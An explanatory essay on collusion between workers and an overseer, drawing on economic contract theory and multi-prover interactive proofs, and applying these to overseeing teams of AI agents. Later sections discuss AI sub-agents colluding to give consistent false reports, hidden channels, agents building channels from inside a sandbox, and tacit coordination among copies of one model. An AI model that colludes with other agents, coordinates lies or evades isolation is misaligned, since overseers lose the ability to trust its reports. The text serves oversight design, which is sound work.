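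Mookherjee describes a similar scheme against vertical collusion, proposed by Motta. The worker can choose a contract that does away with the supervisor, which works like an amnesty for workers who report on themselves. The scheme removes all of the cost of collusion, provided the worker and supervisor can't coordinate before they accept the overseer's terms.

These schemes all give a worker something to gain by abandoning the collusion. They are good at removing joint lies that each worker tells because they expect the other to lie too. If the workers have made a deal, the schemes' effect depends on what makes them keep it.

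### Binding pacts, promises and repeated jobs

Suppose first that the workers in the audit example can make a binding pact. If they both say "hard" on an easy job, they earn 20 between them, and the reward of 12 doesn't stop them because the pact keeps either from claiming it. Raising the reward doesn't help. Once it exceeds the fine of 15, the pair can stage a disagreement on every job, even hard ones, and share the difference.

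The overseer therefore has to audit some of the matching "hard" reports. If it audits a share q of them and fines each liar 15, the pact earns the pair 20(1 − q) − 30q on an easy job, which falls to zero at q = 0.4. Half of all jobs are hard, so honest workers send matching "hard" reports half the time. At 30 per audit, the audits cost 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6 per job on average. If the overseer did nothing, the pact would cost it 10 per job.

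A larger fine makes the audits cheaper because the overseer can do fewer of them. With a fine of f, the overseer has to audit a share 10/(10 + f), so a fine of 40 would halve the cost to 3. With a fine below 5, the audits cost more than the lies, and the overseer would lose less by tolerating the lies. If the audits work, they never catch anyone, so someone will eventually suggest cutting them, but the overseer has to keep paying for them.

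Now suppose the workers can talk but can't bind themselves, and they promise each other to say "hard". A worker who expects the colleague to keep the promise gets 10 for keeping it too and 12 for saying "easy". A worker who expects the colleague to break it should also say "easy". So if they care only about the money from this one job, letting them talk changes nothing, because neither has a reason to keep the promise. Experiments can test whether real people keep such promises anyway.

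Repetition changes this. Suppose the two expect to work together indefinitely, and that each values a payoff on the next job at δ times the same payoff now, one on the job after that at δ², and so on. The weight δ is low for workers who are impatient or who doubt that they will meet again. They agree to say "hard" on every easy job, and to go back to honesty for good if either breaks the pact. Breaking it gains a worker 2 now. It costs 5 on each later job, because half of those jobs will be easy and worth 10. The pact holds if

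5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/7.

That is a low bar. A worker could value the next job at less than a third of this one and still keep the pact. The overseer can raise the bar to 1/2 by raising the reward to 15, the most it can offer without inviting staged disagreements. It can also audit some matching reports, as it would against a binding pact. With the reward at 12, the audits have the following effect:

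| Share of matching "hard" reports audited | Average cost per job | Weight on the next job needed to sustain the pact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 6 | No weight is enough |

A pact that rests on repetition is easier to break than a binding one, and an overseer who can shorten the workers' relationship may not need audits. If the workers know which job is their last, they have no reason to lie on it. They then have no future cooperation to protect on the job before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. An AI sub-agent that shuts down when its task ends has no next job of its own, but it may still have a reason to collude if it cares how later copies of the same model fare.

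### The third party

Most economists have nevertheless studied binding pacts. The standard approach comes from *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997), which studies what an overseer can do when workers collude but each still has private information. In its model, a third party arranges the side agreement. The third party knows nothing about the workers at first, so it asks each of them privately for their information. It then tells them both what to report and moves money between them to maximize their combined payoff.

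The third party works under three restrictions. It can't add money of its own, so one worker must pay whatever the other receives. Each worker must have a reason to tell it the truth. And each must do at least as well by joining the pact as by refusing. If either refuses, the two report to the overseer separately.

Nobody thinks that most colluding workers employ such a third party. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998, published in 2000), Laffont and Martimort call the third party a black box for the repeated dealings that produce collusion. Assuming a third party gives an upper bound on what the workers can achieve, so an overseer who is safe under that assumption is also safe from weaker pacts, but may spend more than necessary. Tirole argued in 1992, in a passage that Glover quotes, that if repetition enforces side agreements, it is better to model repetition directly,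 because that exposes something the overseer can control. The audit example supports this, since deterring a binding pact costs 6 per job and deterring a repeated one may cost much less.

The overseer might also ask the workers about the pact itself. Laffont and Martimort saw no natural end to such questions, because the third party could also tell the workers how to answer them. They excluded these questions from their model, which favours the colluders.

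### What collusion does to cross-checks

When workers can collude, the overseer's scheme has to satisfy coalition constraints as well as the usual individual ones. The coalition constraints resemble Tirole's conditions for a supervisor and a worker, but private information inside the group makes them harder to write down.

In Laffont and Martimort's second paper, two people report how much they value a public good such as a park, and the government decides its size and taxes them. Each unit is worth either H or L to a person, where H is larger. Write x for the size of the park and T for the two people's total tax, with their reports in brackets. The two constraints that matter most are:

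- 2H·x(H,H) − T(H,H) ≥ 2H·x(H,L) − T(H,L), so two people with high valuations gain nothing if one of them claims a low one.
- (H + L − d)·x(H,L) − T(H,L) ≥ (H + L − d)·x(L,L) − T(L,L), so a mixed pair gains nothing if both claim low valuations.

The term d comes from private information. The person with the high valuation could understate it to the third party too, and pay less within the group. To prevent that, the third party has to let this person keep some of the gains, so the group acts as if it valued the park less than it does. If the two could prove their valuations to each other, d would be zero.

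These constraints rule out the large bets that Cremer and McLean's method needs. In the labour example, suppose the two workers can show each other their costs. Both jobs get done whatever they report, so they will send whichever pair of reports pays them the most in total. The overseer can prevent this only by paying the same total for every pair of reports. It can still have the workers bet against each other, but that doesn't lower the total, so the cross-check saves nothing and the overseer is back to paying 40.

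In the public-good model, the government can also adjust the size of the park, and the effect of collusion depends on how correlated people's valuations are. If they are uncorrelated, collusion does not hurt the government. If they have a weak positive correlation, the government has to leave money with people who have high valuations and build a smaller park than it would without collusion. Even a tiny correlation would let the government reach the ideal outcome if people did not collude, but when they do, the outcome is only slightly different from the one with no correlation, so collusion removes almost all the benefit of cross-checking their reports.

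When the correlation is almost perfect, the outcome depends heavily on whether the two people can prove their valuations to each other. If they can't, the government can threaten to build nothing when their reports differ. This does little harm, because honest reports rarely differ. It also makes the internal discount d work against the colluders, and the government gets close to the ideal outcome. If they can prove their valuations, the threat no longer works. The government then does best to build the same park after mixed reports as after two low ones, so its decision ignores much of what they reported.

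### When colluders can't trust each other's information

*Failure to Collude in the Presence of Asymmetric Information* (Jeon, 2005) describes a case in which private information prevents collusion entirely. A firm has two divisions that make complementary parts, and neither division can be made to lose money. When the divisions' costs are strongly correlated, the firm's best policy is to order less when their reports differ than when both report high costs. If one division has low costs and the other high, they would like to both report high costs, because the low-cost division earns more on a larger order.

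The coalition can't profit from the lie. A larger order for high-cost divisions also makes it more tempting for the low-cost division to claim high costs to the third party. The third party has to pay it extra to tell the truth, and that payment is more than the lie brings in. The firm therefore does as well as if the divisions couldn't collude, whatever the correlation between their costs. But the firm had less to lose from collusion in this case, because the divisions can't lose money, which rules out Cremer and McLean's bets even without collusion.

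In these models, how easily workers can collude depends heavily on whether they can prove things to each other or only assert them. If they can only assert things, each colluder has the same problem as the overseer, which is not knowing whether the other is lying. Shared files or logs could remove that problem, as could having seen the same thing, as the workers in the audit example have. Workers with identical information are the easiest to cross-check when isolated, but they can also agree on a lie most easily if they are able to communicate.

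### Che and Kim's fixed price

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives the most optimistic result. It shows that in a wide range of cases collusion costs the overseer nothing, even if the overseer doesn't know how the workers collude or whose interests the pact serves.

In their opening example, a buyer needs one item from either of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each supplier knows only its own cost. If the suppliers don't collude, the buyer's best option is an auction in which the lower bidder gets the job and receives the higher bid. The average price is 2/3. If the suppliers do collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

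Che and Kim's buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the supplier who loses the auction. The loser then pays the winner the amount of the winning bid, and the winner does the job. A supplier with cost θ does best to bid 1/2 + θ/3, so the cheaper supplier still wins. Each supplier expects to earn as much as in the ordinary auction, where the buyer also pays 2/3 on average, but now no combination of bids can change what the buyer pays. The suppliers already keep whatever they save, so they have nothing to gain from rigging the auction. The buyer could get the same result by paying 2/3 to a consortium of the two suppliers and letting them decide who does the work.

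This is Tirole's idea of selling the firm to the supervisor, applied to a group. In the general version, the overseer pays the group the value of what it delivers minus a fixed sum, and divides the money so that each worker's expected pay for any given report is the same as under the best scheme without collusion.

The overseer's best plan often involves deliberate waste, such as ordering too little from high-cost workers so that it can pay low-cost workers less rent. A group that pays the overseer a fixed sum and keeps the rest would like to undo that waste. But to learn its members' costs, it would have to pay them the same information rents that the overseer was trying to avoid. The overseer has already picked the plan that leaves the most after rents, so any other plan would leave the group too little to pay the fixed sum. Even if the members shared their information freely, the overseer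 would still receive that sum.

Correlated information makes the payments harder to construct. With two workers who each have two possible costs, the overseer must choose eight payments that satisfy twelve equations, which is usually impossible. This agrees with Laffont and Martimort's finding that collusion by a correlated pair is costly to the overseer. Adding a third worker with three possible costs raises the number of payments to 36 but the number of equations to only 29. With three or more workers, the overseer can therefore usually do as well as Cremer and McLean's seller, even if all the workers collude.

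### How far the conditions hold

The fixed price fails if the workers can collude before they accept it. Two suppliers who compare costs first will reject the buyer's price of 2/3 whenever both their costs exceed it, which happens one time in nine. Theoretical results on this early collusion are mixed. Mookherjee and colleagues cite later work on auctions in which the buyer or seller still loses nothing, at least when costs can take any value in a range. But Quesada, in *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem*, found that the best contract without collusion no longer works if the workers collude before accepting and can threaten to punish a colleague who refuses to join.

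Timing matters just as much in the audit example. When workers are honest, the overseer budgets 20 for a hard job and nothing for an easy one, an average of 10 per job. The overseer could instead give each worker 5 for every job and ask for no reports. That costs the same 10, makes lying pointless and saves the 6 spent on audits. But the workers must commit before they learn which jobs are hard, or they will turn the hard ones down.

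The workers must also be able to bear losses. Each would lose 5 on every hard job. Che and Kim's suppliers can lose money too. If their costs are 0.8 and 0.9, they bid about 0.77 and 0.80. The winner receives 0.77 for work that costs 0.8, and the loser receives 0.67 but passes on 0.77. Workers who dislike risk want compensation for such losses, and workers without savings can't cover them at all. In the audit example, the fixed budget is still the better deal if the compensation is less than 6 per job.

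Che and Kim also assume that everyone agrees on how likely each cost is. The bids in their example are right only if both suppliers believe that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer knows that they believe it. Che and Kim thought that relaxing this assumption would probably make collusion costly to the buyer again.

The overseer must also be free to treat workers differently. Laffont and Martimort's first paper found that collusion between workers with uncorrelated costs is harmless if the overseer can offer them different terms but, as Mookherjee explains, harmful if the terms must be the same. A rule of equal treatment might come from a sense of fairness, or from the overseer's inability to track more than the workers' total costs. In *Collusion and Delegation*, Laffont and Martimort (1995) attribute the rule to limits on communication, which are common in an organization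 whose overseer is already overloaded.

Collusion among only some of the workers is another difficulty, because they may cheat their colleagues as well as the overseer. If the workers' costs are uncorrelated, Che and Kim's overseer can often handle this by identifying two workers who would belong to any coalition and making them bear the risk of everyone else's pay. Whether the overseer can handle it when costs are correlated is an open question. An overseer with three workers may be protected when all three collude but not when only two do.

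In the model, workers can also lie only about their costs, because the overseer sees what they deliver and knows what it is worth. But an overseer who pays a fixed price for an inspection still has to find out whether it was done. If workers can fake the work, a fixed price gives them good reason to do so. Many tasks that people give to AI workers, such as reviewing code or checking sources, have the same problem. An AI worker also has no savings to pay for a missed flaw, so the overseer can't sell it the job and would have to rely on audits or on keeping the workers apart.

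## When agreements among workers help the overseer

In most of the models so far, the overseer would do better if side agreements were impossible. But workers who make deals with each other can also stop each other from slacking, and they are often better able to do this than the overseer. Around 1990, several economists worked out when this benefit outweighs the harm from collusion.

### What the workers can see

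Suppose two workers each choose how hard to work, and the overseer sees only their output, which depends partly on luck. Pay tied to output makes the workers bear risk, and they want compensation for it. The workers can insure each other through a side agreement in which the luckier one pays the unluckier one. They can also use the agreement to discipline each other, with each promising to work hard as long as the other does.

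Itoh (1990), in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, found that agreements in which workers only insure each other never help the overseer. Workers who can't see each other's effort can only make deals that depend on output. The overseer sees output too, so it could have put any such deal in the contract. Insured workers also have less reason to work hard, because each bears only part of the result of their own effort.

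Side agreements lower the overseer's costs instead of raising them when the workers can see each other's effort perfectly and the overseer can't. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 50% of the value of their own output, and luck affects their outputs independently. The overseer then switches to paying each of them 25% of both outputs. Ana's effort still earns the two of them 50% of what it produces, but half of that now goes to Ben, so he has a reason to make sure she works. If they agree on how hard to work, they choose the same effort as before. Each now bears half of two separate risks instead of all of one, which halves the variance of each worker's pay, so the overseer can pay them less for bearing risk. The published version of *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* shows more generally that, under suitable assumptions, the overseer can get any pair of effort levels at lower cost when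 workers can make side agreements.

Mutual monitoring is most useful to an overseer who can't rely on cross-checking workers' reports. If Ana can see how hard Ben works, the overseer could ask her. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, accepts that a suitable reporting scheme could reach the ideal outcome if the workers made no side agreements. But Itoh argues that effort is often hard to specify in a contract, even when colleagues recognize it easily. Workers who can make deals would also agree on what to report.

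### The same link under two kinds of pay

When workers' luck is correlated, the overseer can also pay them for outperforming each other. Two salespeople in one territory face the same market, for example, so paying each for doing better than the other removes much of their shared luck from their pay. But it also gives them a reason to slow down together.

For a numerical case, suppose each worker's output is their effort plus luck. An effort of *e* costs the worker *e*²/200. Luck has a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between the workers, and each wants compensation equal to a sixth of the variance of their pay. The overseer considers two contracts:

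- Relative pay: a salary of 12.5, plus 50% of the worker's own output, minus 25% of the colleague's.
- Team pay: 25% of the two workers' combined output, with no salary.

The table gives each worker's effort and the overseer's profit from the pair.

| | Isolated | Linked, effort hidden | Linked, effort visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative pay | Effort 50, profit 50 | Effort 12.5, profit −6.25 | Effort 25, profit 12.5 |
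| Team pay | Effort 25, profit 25 | Effort 25, profit 25 | Effort 50, profit 50 |

Under relative pay, one more unit of output from Ana raises her pay by 0.50 and lowers Ben's by 0.25. If Ana is isolated, she ignores Ben's loss and works until the burden of another unit of effort equals 0.50, which happens at an effort of 50. If the two can see and agree on each other's effort, they consider only their joint gain of 0.25, so each stops at 25. Under team pay, another unit earns Ana 0.25 and the pair 0.50 in total, so the same agreement doubles each worker's effort from 25 to 50.

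In the middle column, the workers can make deals but can't see each other's effort. If they pool their pay and split it equally under relative pay, Ana keeps only 0.125 of each extra unit she produces, so she does very little and the overseer loses money. Under team pay they already earn the same amount, so pooling changes nothing.

The profit of 25 from isolated workers on team pay is an overestimate, because they would turn down that contract, which wouldn't compensate them for their risk. If the overseer added enough salary to make them accept, its profit would fall to about 19.

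The overseer here does equally well with isolated workers on relative pay and with linked workers who can see each other on team pay. That depends on the correlation of 0.5. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, found that there is a cut-off: below some level of correlation the overseer gains from letting workers trade with each other, and above it the overseer loses. If the overseer chooses the best shares for each correlation ρ, Itoh's formulas give these profits in the worked case:

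- Isolated, relative pay: 100 / (1 + 4(1 − ρ²)/3)
- Linked with visible effort, team pay: 100 / (1 + 2(1 + ρ)/3)

Linking the workers raises the profit from 43 to 60 when there is no correlation, but lowers it from 80 to 44 when the correlation is 0.9. For identical workers, the switch from raising profit to lowering it comes at a correlation of 0.5, however much they dislike risk.

Economists have since looked for these effects in people, in Towry's laboratory experiment and in a study of fruit pickers on relative pay.

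### What else the gain depends on

Itoh assumed that workers always keep their agreements. Glover describes models without this assumption, in which workers deal with each other repeatedly and the overseer uses measures of their total performance to make them monitor each other. In the worked case, a worker who secretly breaks the agreement to work hard under team pay gains about 3.1 on that job. If the colleague then stops cooperating for good, the worker loses about 3.1 on every later job. The agreement therefore holds if workers value the next job at least half as much as this one. However, the overseer has to add about 3.1 to each worker's pay, because otherwise workers would have nothing to lose by quitting once the agreement broke down.

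The agreement to slow down under relative pay has the same patience threshold of one half, if the workers don't pool their pay. Workers patient enough to keep each other working are also patient enough to cheat the overseer together, and the pay scheme determines which they do.

The workers also need to be fairly similar. When two workers share tasks and can make deals, they divide the work in whatever way places the least burden on the two of them together. This suits the overseer if the work burdens both workers similarly and they have similar attitudes to risk, but otherwise the overseer might want a different division.

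If the overseer can see only total output, it cannot base pay on how workers perform relative to each other. A link between similar workers who can see each other's effort then helps the overseer, however correlated their luck is. Itoh found that in one special case, where identical workers do separate tasks and their luck is unrelated, individual output figures become worthless to the overseer. The overseer then doesn't need a supervisor to measure them, so there is no danger of that supervisor colluding with a worker.

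Relative pay also rewards workers for getting in each other's way. The overseer can prevent this by separating them, for instance by putting two candidates for promotion in offices in California and Massachusetts. In factories, large stocks of half-finished parts between workstations separate workers in a similar way. Itoh suggested that this might explain why manufacturers who cut those stocks also moved towards teamwork, but called the idea speculative.

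### Borrowers who vouch for each other

The main example in Varian's *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1989) is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to people in groups of about five. Two members borrowed first, and the others got their loans only if those two repaid. At the time, the bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in the country. Stiglitz, in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, attributed the high recovery rate mostly to peer monitoring. The recovery rates alone don't establish this, since the lenders may have had quite different borrowers.

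Varian's result on insurance is close to Itoh's, but concerns knowledge of bad luck rather than effort. If group members insure each other only against outcomes the lender can see, the lender is no better off and usually worse off. If they insure each other against things it can't see, such as a family illness, the lender gains because the members bear less risk and it can offer them less generous terms.

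Groups can also screen their own members. Suppose the bank lends 1 to each member of a group. A good borrower's project returns 1.5 and a bad borrower's returns nothing. The bank interviews one member at random and rejects the whole group if that person is bad. Four good borrowers can tell who is bad, but a bad borrower who wants to join offers to split the fifth loan among them, 0.25 each. With the bad borrower included, the group has a 4/5 chance of passing the interview. If everyone borrows at once, the good borrowers take the bribe, because each expects to gain 4/5 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6 by accepting and only 0.5 by refusing.

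Now suppose the members borrow in turn, and the bank stops lending after a default. A good borrower has a one-half chance of coming after the bad one and getting only the bribe. Accepting is then worth 4/5 × (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4, so the group refuses. Because the members now bear enough of the cost of a bad colleague, the bank can rely on their knowledge even though they are free to take bribes.

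This arrangement doesn't use members' reports about each other. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* (2002) argues that such reports are valuable even if borrowers can collude on them. It finds that when villagers can't enforce deals with each other that depend on how things turn out, shared liability is efficient with these reports but not without them.

Varian also argued that an overseer should prefer a monitor who lowers the worker's cost of the desired action by a dollar to one who raises the cost of the alternative by a dollar. Both make the desired action more attractive than the alternative, but the first also makes the job more attractive, so the overseer can pay less. By this argument, colleagues who help each other are more useful to the overseer than those who only punish each other.

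However, help between workers can be hard to obtain. In another of Varian's models, a skilled worker can teach an unskilled colleague, who does the job first. If the colleague still produces little, the overseer can infer that the second worker is unskilled too, and would like to demand more from that worker. It has to refrain, because otherwise a skilled worker would do better to teach nothing and pass as unskilled.

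### Putting one worker in charge

An overseer can also contract with only one worker, Ana, and let her make the other, Ben, a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Laffont and Martimort studied this in *Collusion and Delegation*, where two workers with uncorrelated costs make complementary parts. Delegating to Ana is better for the overseer than contracting with each worker separately only when the overseer would have to offer both the same terms, which is when their collusion does harm. Delegation puts the two on unequal terms, which the overseer needs to control collusion but can't arrange directly.

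Mookherjee doubts part of this explanation. Laffont and Martimort assumed that a neutral third party arranges the workers' deal when the overseer contracts with both, but that Ana dictates it when the overseer delegates. The change in bargaining power therefore comes partly from their assumptions. In later models, Ana proposes the deal in both cases. Delegation then can't do better than contracting with both workers, because the overseer could get the same result by offering Ben an empty contract.

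Delegation can also hurt the overseer, because Ana may buy too little from Ben. Suppose a part is worth 36 to the overseer and costs Ben either 10 or 20 to make, with equal probability. An overseer who deals with Ben directly pays 20 and keeps 16. If Ana buys the part instead and is paid only on delivery, she faces the same choice as the overseer in the bribery example. She will offer Ben 20 only if she gets at least 30 for the part. If the overseer pays her 30, it keeps 6. If it pays her 10, it keeps 13 on average, because it gets the part only half the time.

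Delegation looks better when one worker can see the other's effort. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström study a project with two workers, one of whom observes how hard the other works. Neither can be paid less than zero, so the overseer can't fine them. If the overseer asks the observer for a report, the other worker can bribe the observer to make it favourable. Mookherjee explains that the overseer does best by asking for no reports and paying only if the project succeeds. In many cases the overseer can hire one worker as a general contractor, who then pays the other, though in some cases this gives the second worker too little reason to work hard.

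Baliga and Sjöström's model is probably a better guide to AI workers than Itoh's. A language model doesn't need compensation for risk, so spreading risk across a team doesn't save the overseer money. But like the workers in Baliga and Sjöström's model, it can't pay fines, and it may be able to see a colleague's work in more detail than the overseer has time for.

### A test for a proposed link

Before adding a link between workers, a designer can ask whether it would let them learn anything about each other's effort that the overseer doesn't know. If not, the link may still reduce the number of messages needed, but it won't help the workers keep each other honest, and it lets them align their reports. In the audit example, both workers already knew whether the job was hard, so a link could only help them agree on what to say.

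By this standard, letting AI workers message each other is very different from letting them read each other's work logs. If one agent tells another that it has run the tests, that is no better evidence than telling the overseer the same thing, but a log of the test run shows whether it did.

A link that lets workers see each other's effort helps the overseer only if the workers share the benefit of good results and the overseer has a measure of those results that they can't fake. If the overseer judges them by their own reports, knowing each other's work in detail will mostly help them keep their stories consistent.

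## What keeping workers apart can and cannot guarantee

The cross-checks described so far relied on bonuses and fines. Computer scientists have studied a version without payments, in which a weak overseer questions far more capable workers and compares their answers. They have worked out exactly what the overseer gains by keeping the workers apart.

### One prover, or two who can't talk

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power to decide whether a statement is true. The prover may lie, and the verifier chooses its questions partly at random. If the procedure is valid, the verifier will almost always accept a true statement from an honest prover and almost always reject a false statement, whatever the prover does.

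In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that a single prover can convince the verifier of exactly the statements in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. A typical example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

Shamir built on a method that *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (Babai, Fortnow and Lund, 1991) sets out step by step. Suppose the verifier wants to add up a formula over every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables, which is about a million terms and too many for it to compute. The prover states a total. The verifier asks for the sum as a polynomial in the first variable alone, and checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated total. The verifier then picks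 a random number for that variable and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there, using a polynomial in the second variable, and so on.

A prover who lied about the total has to give a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the prover almost certainly has to lie again in the next round. After 20 rounds there are no variables left, and the verifier can compute the last value itself. If the polynomials have degree at most 3 and the verifier picks from 6,000 numbers, the probability that a lie goes undetected is at most 20 × 3 / 6,000, or 1%.

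Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, added a second prover. The two provers can agree on a strategy in advance, but once the questions start they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two such provers can convince the verifier of exactly the statements in NEXP. A true statement in this class has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. For a statement of 100 symbols, it could run to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for anyone to read. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, note that most theorists believe NEXP goes well beyond PSPACE.

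The second prover gives the verifier extra power because a single prover can fit each answer to the questions so far. With two provers, the verifier can ask one of them all its questions and then repeat one, chosen at random, to the other, who doesn't know what else it asked. To be sure of not being caught, the provers have to answer from a script they agreed on beforehand, which the verifier can spot-check like a very long written proof. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the script even once, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing, and it can raise that chance by repeating the whole procedure as often as it likes.

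Provers who can talk freely are equivalent to one prover, so linking them again limits the verifier to checking problems in PSPACE. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that adding a third separated prover doesn't extend what the verifier can check.

### Colouring four points

Suppose six lines connect four points, one line for each pair. Ana and Ben claim that they can colour the points with three colours so that no line connects two points of the same colour. The claim is false, because two of the points must share a colour and a line connects every pair.

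In each round the verifier flips a coin. On heads, it picks a point at random and asks both provers for its colour, and their answers should match. On tails, it picks a line at random and asks Ana for the colour of one end and Ben for the colour of the other, and their answers should differ. Neither prover hears the other's question, so neither can tell which test the verifier is running.

Whatever Ana and Ben have planned, each in effect holds a list with a colour for every point. If their lists are identical, at least one line has the same colour at both ends, and the verifier tests that line with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If their lists differ at some point, the verifier exposes the difference with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Choosing their lists at random doesn't help, because every pair of lists has one of these faults. The verifier therefore catches them in each round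 with probability at least 1/12. Over 50 rounds, they escape with probability at most (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3%.

If the workers can tell each other their questions, the overseer never catches them. They both say "red" when they are asked about the same point, and one says "red" and the other "blue" when they are asked about different points.

Ana and Ben can give acceptable answers to all sixteen possible pairs of questions if Ana secretly sends Ben just one bit. Suppose they plan to call points 1 and 4 red, point 2 green and point 3 blue. Ana always follows the plan, and her bit tells Ben whether her point is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben follows the plan too, except that he calls point 1 green if Ana has one of the last two points, and point 4 blue if she has one of the first two.

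An unreliable link is less damaging. If Ana's bit gets through in 90% of rounds, the verifier still catches the pair in about 1 round in 120. The chance of catching them at least once is only 34% over 50 rounds, but it is back to 98.7% after about 520. An overseer can make up for imperfect isolation by asking more questions, as long as some of those questions reach workers who are cut off from each other.

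### Agreement before and after the questions

Ana and Ben can spend years preparing their lists without improving their chances. Babai and colleagues point out that provers may even talk between rounds, because nothing they say changes the chance of catching them in the next round. Talking helps them cheat only if they do it after hearing a question and before answering it.

In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) used the speed of light to rule out communication between two provers during each round. They placed the provers 60 metres apart, each beside its own verifier, and questioned them about a network of 588 points and 1,097 lines. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel that distance, and each round took at most 192, so no signal could have passed between the provers in time. Half a million rounds took about a second and were enough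 to reduce dishonest provers' chance of passing to e⁻¹⁰⁰.

Even honest provers have to prepare together in these experiments. They must convince the verifiers that a colouring exists without helping them find it, so they share random data in advance to disguise their answers. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025), they agree on a new random shuffle of the colours before each round.

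This suggests a compromise in which the overseer lets the workers talk while they do the job and cuts the link only while it questions them. That would keep most of the savings in messages and duplicated effort, but it is safe only if the questions are good enough.

Instead of isolating the workers, the overseer could have them hand over a complete record before it chooses its questions, and then check entries against those questions. Talking after that wouldn't help the workers, because they could no longer change their answers. With AI workers, the overseer might store their logs where the workers can't edit them, but it would still need a way to tell real logs from invented ones.

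### What the guarantee depends on

Above all, the answers to different questions have to constrain one another. In the earlier audit example, separating two workers who both planned to say "hard" would achieve nothing, because that one false answer fits every question the overseer asks. Workers have to prepare a longer story if the questions are more detailed, but two inspectors who have memorized the same invented record of every part will still agree. Ana and Ben fail because no complete list of colours satisfies the rules and the verifier knows the rules.

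A long calculation is a more practical case. If the final result is wrong, any record that starts from the right figures must contain at least one bad step. An overseer could ask Ana for the result of one step and Ben for the result of the next, check that one follows from the other, and sometimes ask both for the same step. With 200 steps, though, each round might have only about a 1 in 400 chance of catching them, and reading the whole record would be quicker. Babai and colleagues avoid this problem by encoding the record as polynomials, so that one false step spoils a large share of the entries. That works for precisely stated mathematical problems, but there is no obvious way to encode a code review or a market report like this.

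The verifier must also keep its random choices private. Provers who could predict the next question could prepare answers for it. An AI overseer that writes predictable questions would give the same advantage to workers running on the same model.

Keeping workers apart also requires that they have no hidden channels. Babai and colleagues' definition rules out sending information through the timing of messages, and they note that a verifier can enforce this by fixing the order and timing of all messages in advance. That is harder with software that shares machines and files, and AI agents have already built their own channels from inside a sandbox.

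Sending all the questions at once weakens the test, as Fortnow and colleagues discovered after assuming the opposite in an earlier version of their paper. In their example, each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit. A prover scores 1 if the bit it receives or the bit it sends is 1, and 0 otherwise. The pair wins if their scores differ. The best plan wins half the time, so if the rounds are played one after the other, they win two in a row a quarter of the time. But if each prover receives the bits for both rounds together, it can reply 0, 0 when both its bits are 0, and 1, 1 otherwise. Each then scores 0, 0 with probability 1/4 and 1, 1 with probability 3/4, so they win both rounds with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. A questionnaire with 50 items may therefore be much weaker evidence than 50 questions asked one at a time.

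Separation holds up even when provers share quantum entanglement, which lets them coordinate, without sending a message, more closely than any plan made in advance allows. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, proved that a verifier can still check every statement in NEXP with such provers.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler argues that people could use very capable AI systems safely without trusting any one of them, because collusion among the systems would be fragile. According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adapted from an earlier technical report, collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know all this about one another. It is also easier if the plan still works when some of them refuse to take part. Drexler therefore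 recommends using many different systems with few channels between them, having each answer one question at a time without remembering the previous one, and arranging them so that a single defector can spoil a plan to collude.

Drexler adds that these are mostly good engineering choices anyway. Developers get better answers if several different systems propose solutions and several others look for faults. The economic models above also support the advice to avoid repeated dealings.

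The argument that more reviewers make exposure more likely depends heavily on their diversity. Suppose ten systems review a false report, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none exposes it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with one reviewer.

A common objection is that systems much cleverer than their overseer would see, without discussing it, that they all do better by cooperating. Each could predict how the others reason, and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. Copies of one model seem the most likely to manage this, since a copy can learn a lot about the others from its own reasoning. Drexler thinks those who call collusion inevitable haven't made their case. But showing that some arrangements prevent collusion doesn't show that the usual ones do, and developers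 often build teams from a single model because it's convenient.

### Copies that think alike

Language models can coordinate to some extent without talking. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players see a short list, such as five times of the week, and earn points only if they choose the same item as an unknown partner. The coordination score is about 1 if players choose at random and equals the number of options if everyone always agrees.

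When asked to coordinate, people averaged 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham questions. On the same two sets, three large models from Meta's Llama family scored 2.24 and 2.50, and two from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 1.92 and 2.14. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group, which supports Drexler's advice to use diverse systems.

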